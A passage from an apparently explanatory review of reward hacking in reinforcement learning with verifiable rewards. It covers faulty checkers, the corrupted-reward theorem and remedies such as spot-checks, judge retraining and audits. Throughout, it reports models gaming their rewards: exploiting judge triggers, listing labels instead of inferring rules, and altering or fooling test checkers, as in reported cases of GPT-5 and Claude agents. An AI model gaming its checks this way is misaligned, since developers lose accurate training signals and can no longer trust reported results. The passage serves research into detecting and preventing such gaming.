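Moya and colleagues derive a related condition for an idealised learner. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a right answer, an accepted wrong answer and a rejected answer, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows whenever

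(h − g) · (g − n) + q · |h − g|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. Like conditional advantage, it can also be negative. The second term is never negative and grows as accepted errors become more common, so an increase in these errors can lead to further increases. In a small simulation, the policy kept improving when 10 percent of accepted answers were initially wrong. At 30 percent it improved and then got worse, and at 50 percent it got worse throughout.

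### How often to consult a trusted checker

If an accurate checker exists but is impractical to use at every training step, a developer can use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues alternated between an accurate checker and a faulty one. For the faults that had stalled learning, using the accurate checker for one step in ten was mostly enough that learning was only delayed. For the "python" fault, one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, while one step in two prevented it.

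In most cases, the models learned to get the sum right while still including the trigger. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same mark, which provided no training signal, so all the useful learning came from the accurate checker.

Another of their experiments suggests that spot-checking can help without the need to check every answer. They made the keyword fault operate only some of the time and otherwise gave the answer its true mark, which has the same effect as spot-checking a random share of the answers. With 20 percent spot-checked, the "python" fault no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. With 50 percent, the models never exploited the fault. The recovery at 20 percent makes sense because a wrong answer with the keyword earned 0.8 on average, while a right answer still earned 1. When the fault always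 operates, both earn 1, so the reward does not push the model back toward right answers.

### The corrupted-reward theorem

Researchers knew well before RLVR that a learner with a faulty reward needs information from another source. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward in each state may differ from the true reward in any way. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In another, an imaginary household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

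They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its world. If nothing limits how the observed reward may differ from the true one, then for every policy π

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ · worst-case regret of the worst policy

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r. The errors also differ, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Any policy therefore behaves identically in the two worlds, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step. If its true rewards total 90 over 100 steps in one world, they total 10 in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Moya and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their two worlds with identical checkers.

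That result allows every reward to be false, so Everitt and colleagues added assumptions that should make the problem easy: the agent can reach every state and stay there, most states have fairly high true rewards, and only a few rewards are false. They still constructed cases in which an agent's regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states whose rewards might be false. With 100 such states, regret approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1 point per step. This applies even to an agent that knows some rewards may be false and tries to infer the true ones, because it has no evidence about which states to distrust.

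In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so if the sensor in the shower is broken, the agent has no other way to learn the shower's value. The result changes if the agent can also learn about the shower from other states, for example from a person's evaluation or a written description. If at most k states give false information, and more than 2k states provide information about the shower's reward, most of that information must be true. Information from one state known to be reliable would also be enough. Everitt and colleagues proved that if one of these conditions holds for every state, the agent can learn all the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero.

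This proof assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. That assumption fits a broken sensor but not a set of program tests that overlooks a case, because running the same tests on another computer gives the same wrong result. Catching that kind of error requires a second checker that makes different mistakes.

### Why ability can make things worse

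*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether better agents exploit faulty rewards more. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations, covering road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of journey time, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers then trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

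For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more observed reward but less true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. In the traffic simulation, for example, small networks learned to merge without disturbing the other cars much, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp, as in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. A developer could not have predicted this change from the smaller networks' results.

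Factors other than size can also make a policy more capable. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the observed reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Four of the rewards did no such harm. In one, the experimenters rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving without shooting and measured success by the game's score. Better pilots survived longer and scored more points while doing so. The insulin result also depends on how the true reward is defined. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a poor patient. A patient with good insurance would probably not consider it a failure.

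The observed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of these cases, so a developer who checked the correlation could have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did at most slightly better than chance in at least one simulation.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar limit on what weak policies can exploit. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the checker error triggered by that word had no effect on it. But greater ability did not protect a model, since a 32-billion-parameter OLMo collapsed like the smaller ones.

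### Judges and rules that nobody sabotaged

Checkers with natural faults have produced the same results. In training runs that Gupta and Joshi collect, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a language model judge that often accepted stock phrases used to introduce an explanation. One such phrase eventually made up 94 percent of the policy's outputs. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics. Five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. An empty answer is about the easiest trigger for a policy to find, and the policy can give it to any question.

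Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a policy learned to fool a judge that writes out its assessment, and the observed reward diverged from the true reward at around step 450. A judge that only classifies answers remained reliable. Reward models that score individual steps of reasoning failed when Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used them to score whole answers, and one small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 percent.

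Exploitation may take hundreds of steps to appear. In experiments with judges that mark answers against a list of criteria, researchers planted eight biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 50-step trial run would have shown no exploitation of any of the eight judges.

Exact checking rules can also fail if they test the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to infer a logical rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example its correct label. Models trained with this checker stopped inferring rules and instead listed each example's label, which earned the same reward.

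Training can be harder to interpret when a policy can alter the checker. In experiments by Wu and Tang (2026), early attempts to do so failed and the policy returned to legitimate solutions, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up gaming the checker 99.9 percent of the time and solving 1.2 percent of the programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that gaming can also come from earlier training. They first trained six models on another model's solutions, of which only 1.2 percent gamed the tests. Two of the six then began gaming the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Both were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar size, largely did not game the tests, so model size is a poor guide to whether a model will find a fault.

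Leading commercial models also game scorers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found the label-listing shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-5, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which it classes as models trained without RLVR. These models differ in many other ways, so the paper's own training runs are better evidence of the cause. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 13 frontier models exploited the scripts grading their work at rates from 0 to 22.3 percent. Developers have also reported cases, such as the Claude agents that gamed their score in Anthropic's weak-to-strong research. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns to game its rewards can start to misbehave more generally.

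### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some natural faults are nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 problems from MBPP. The reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, in one set of runs and from a newer set of about 105 per problem in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data.

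The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on held-out problems the model trained on the better tests was ahead by only 0.20 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests barely rose during training, from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. Gupta and Joshi report that it still hadn't grown when training continued to 800 steps.

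These errors are as systematic as the "python" fault, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. The difference is probably that each fault affects only one problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for sorting a list is useless for counting vowels, so the model has no general habit to learn. Zhang's data fit this explanation. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and showed no signs of deliberate shortcuts. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake.

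The marks also did little to push the model toward wrong programs. If a right and a wrong program in the same group are both accepted, they get the same advantage. Training favors wrong programs only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program.

The result is only partly reassuring. Training on the better tests improved the model by just 2 to 3 points on unseen MBPP problems, which left little improvement for the faulty tests to spoil. On the 47 unseen problems whose original tests were leaky, the model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on the better tests. Zhang treats this difference as exploratory, since it depended heavily on a few problems and did not clearly recur in two other model families. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable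 model might find general weaknesses in tests that these could not.

### Remedies tested during training

Retraining the judge on known triggers is effective against those triggers. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on examples that had fooled it, then repeated the training runs. The average number of wrongly accepted answers per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen on two datasets recurred. But a new search found other triggers, which fooled the retrained judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time. The policy hadn't found these by the end of training. The experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it is unknown whether a longer run or a stronger policy would find them.

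A structural check permanently closes the loophole it targets but does not close others. For the logic puzzles, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tested each answer on a second puzzle with the same logical structure, where a genuine rule still works but a list of labels fails. Training with this check eliminated the shortcut. The method requires restating a puzzle without changing its logic, which is easy for artificial puzzles but hard for something like a medical question.

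Wu and Tang instead penalised signs of cheating inside the model. They compared the model's internal signals on contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction associated with shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. Phi-4-mini's rate of gaming the checker fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. Suppressing the same signals while the model wrote its answers, without changing the training, left the rate of gaming at 72.3 percent. The test covered one kind of exploit, and the method needs access to the model's internals. A policy that trains against such a penalty for long enough might learn to cheat in ways that the signals don't reveal.

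Repairing the tests removes errors at their source, and Zhang found a way to decide which tests to repair first that takes little compute. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. The share of accepted programs that failed the newer tests predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false rewards. Such repairs make the training score more accurate, though in this experiment even replacing all the tests barely improved the model.

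*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) likewise proposes looking for faults before training, by running the checker on many test inputs. This can find a program checker that accepts printed text as proof of success. But it cannot show which faults a policy would learn to exploit, because the conditional advantage of a fault depends on the model.

Moya and colleagues corrected the policy during training with audits, in which an auditor labels some accepted answers as right or wrong. The method then makes the audited errors less probable, but removes any part of this correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the checker accepts every right answer and the audits are representative, the probability taken from errors has to go to right answers.

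Moya and colleagues tested a correction that involves auditing answers the checker accepts. The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each question included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. The share of right answers was 97.2 percent when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2 percent when a quarter were. The task was built to be exploitable, and the model had seen examples of the shortcut before this training began. The auditor never made a mistake, and Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to later work.
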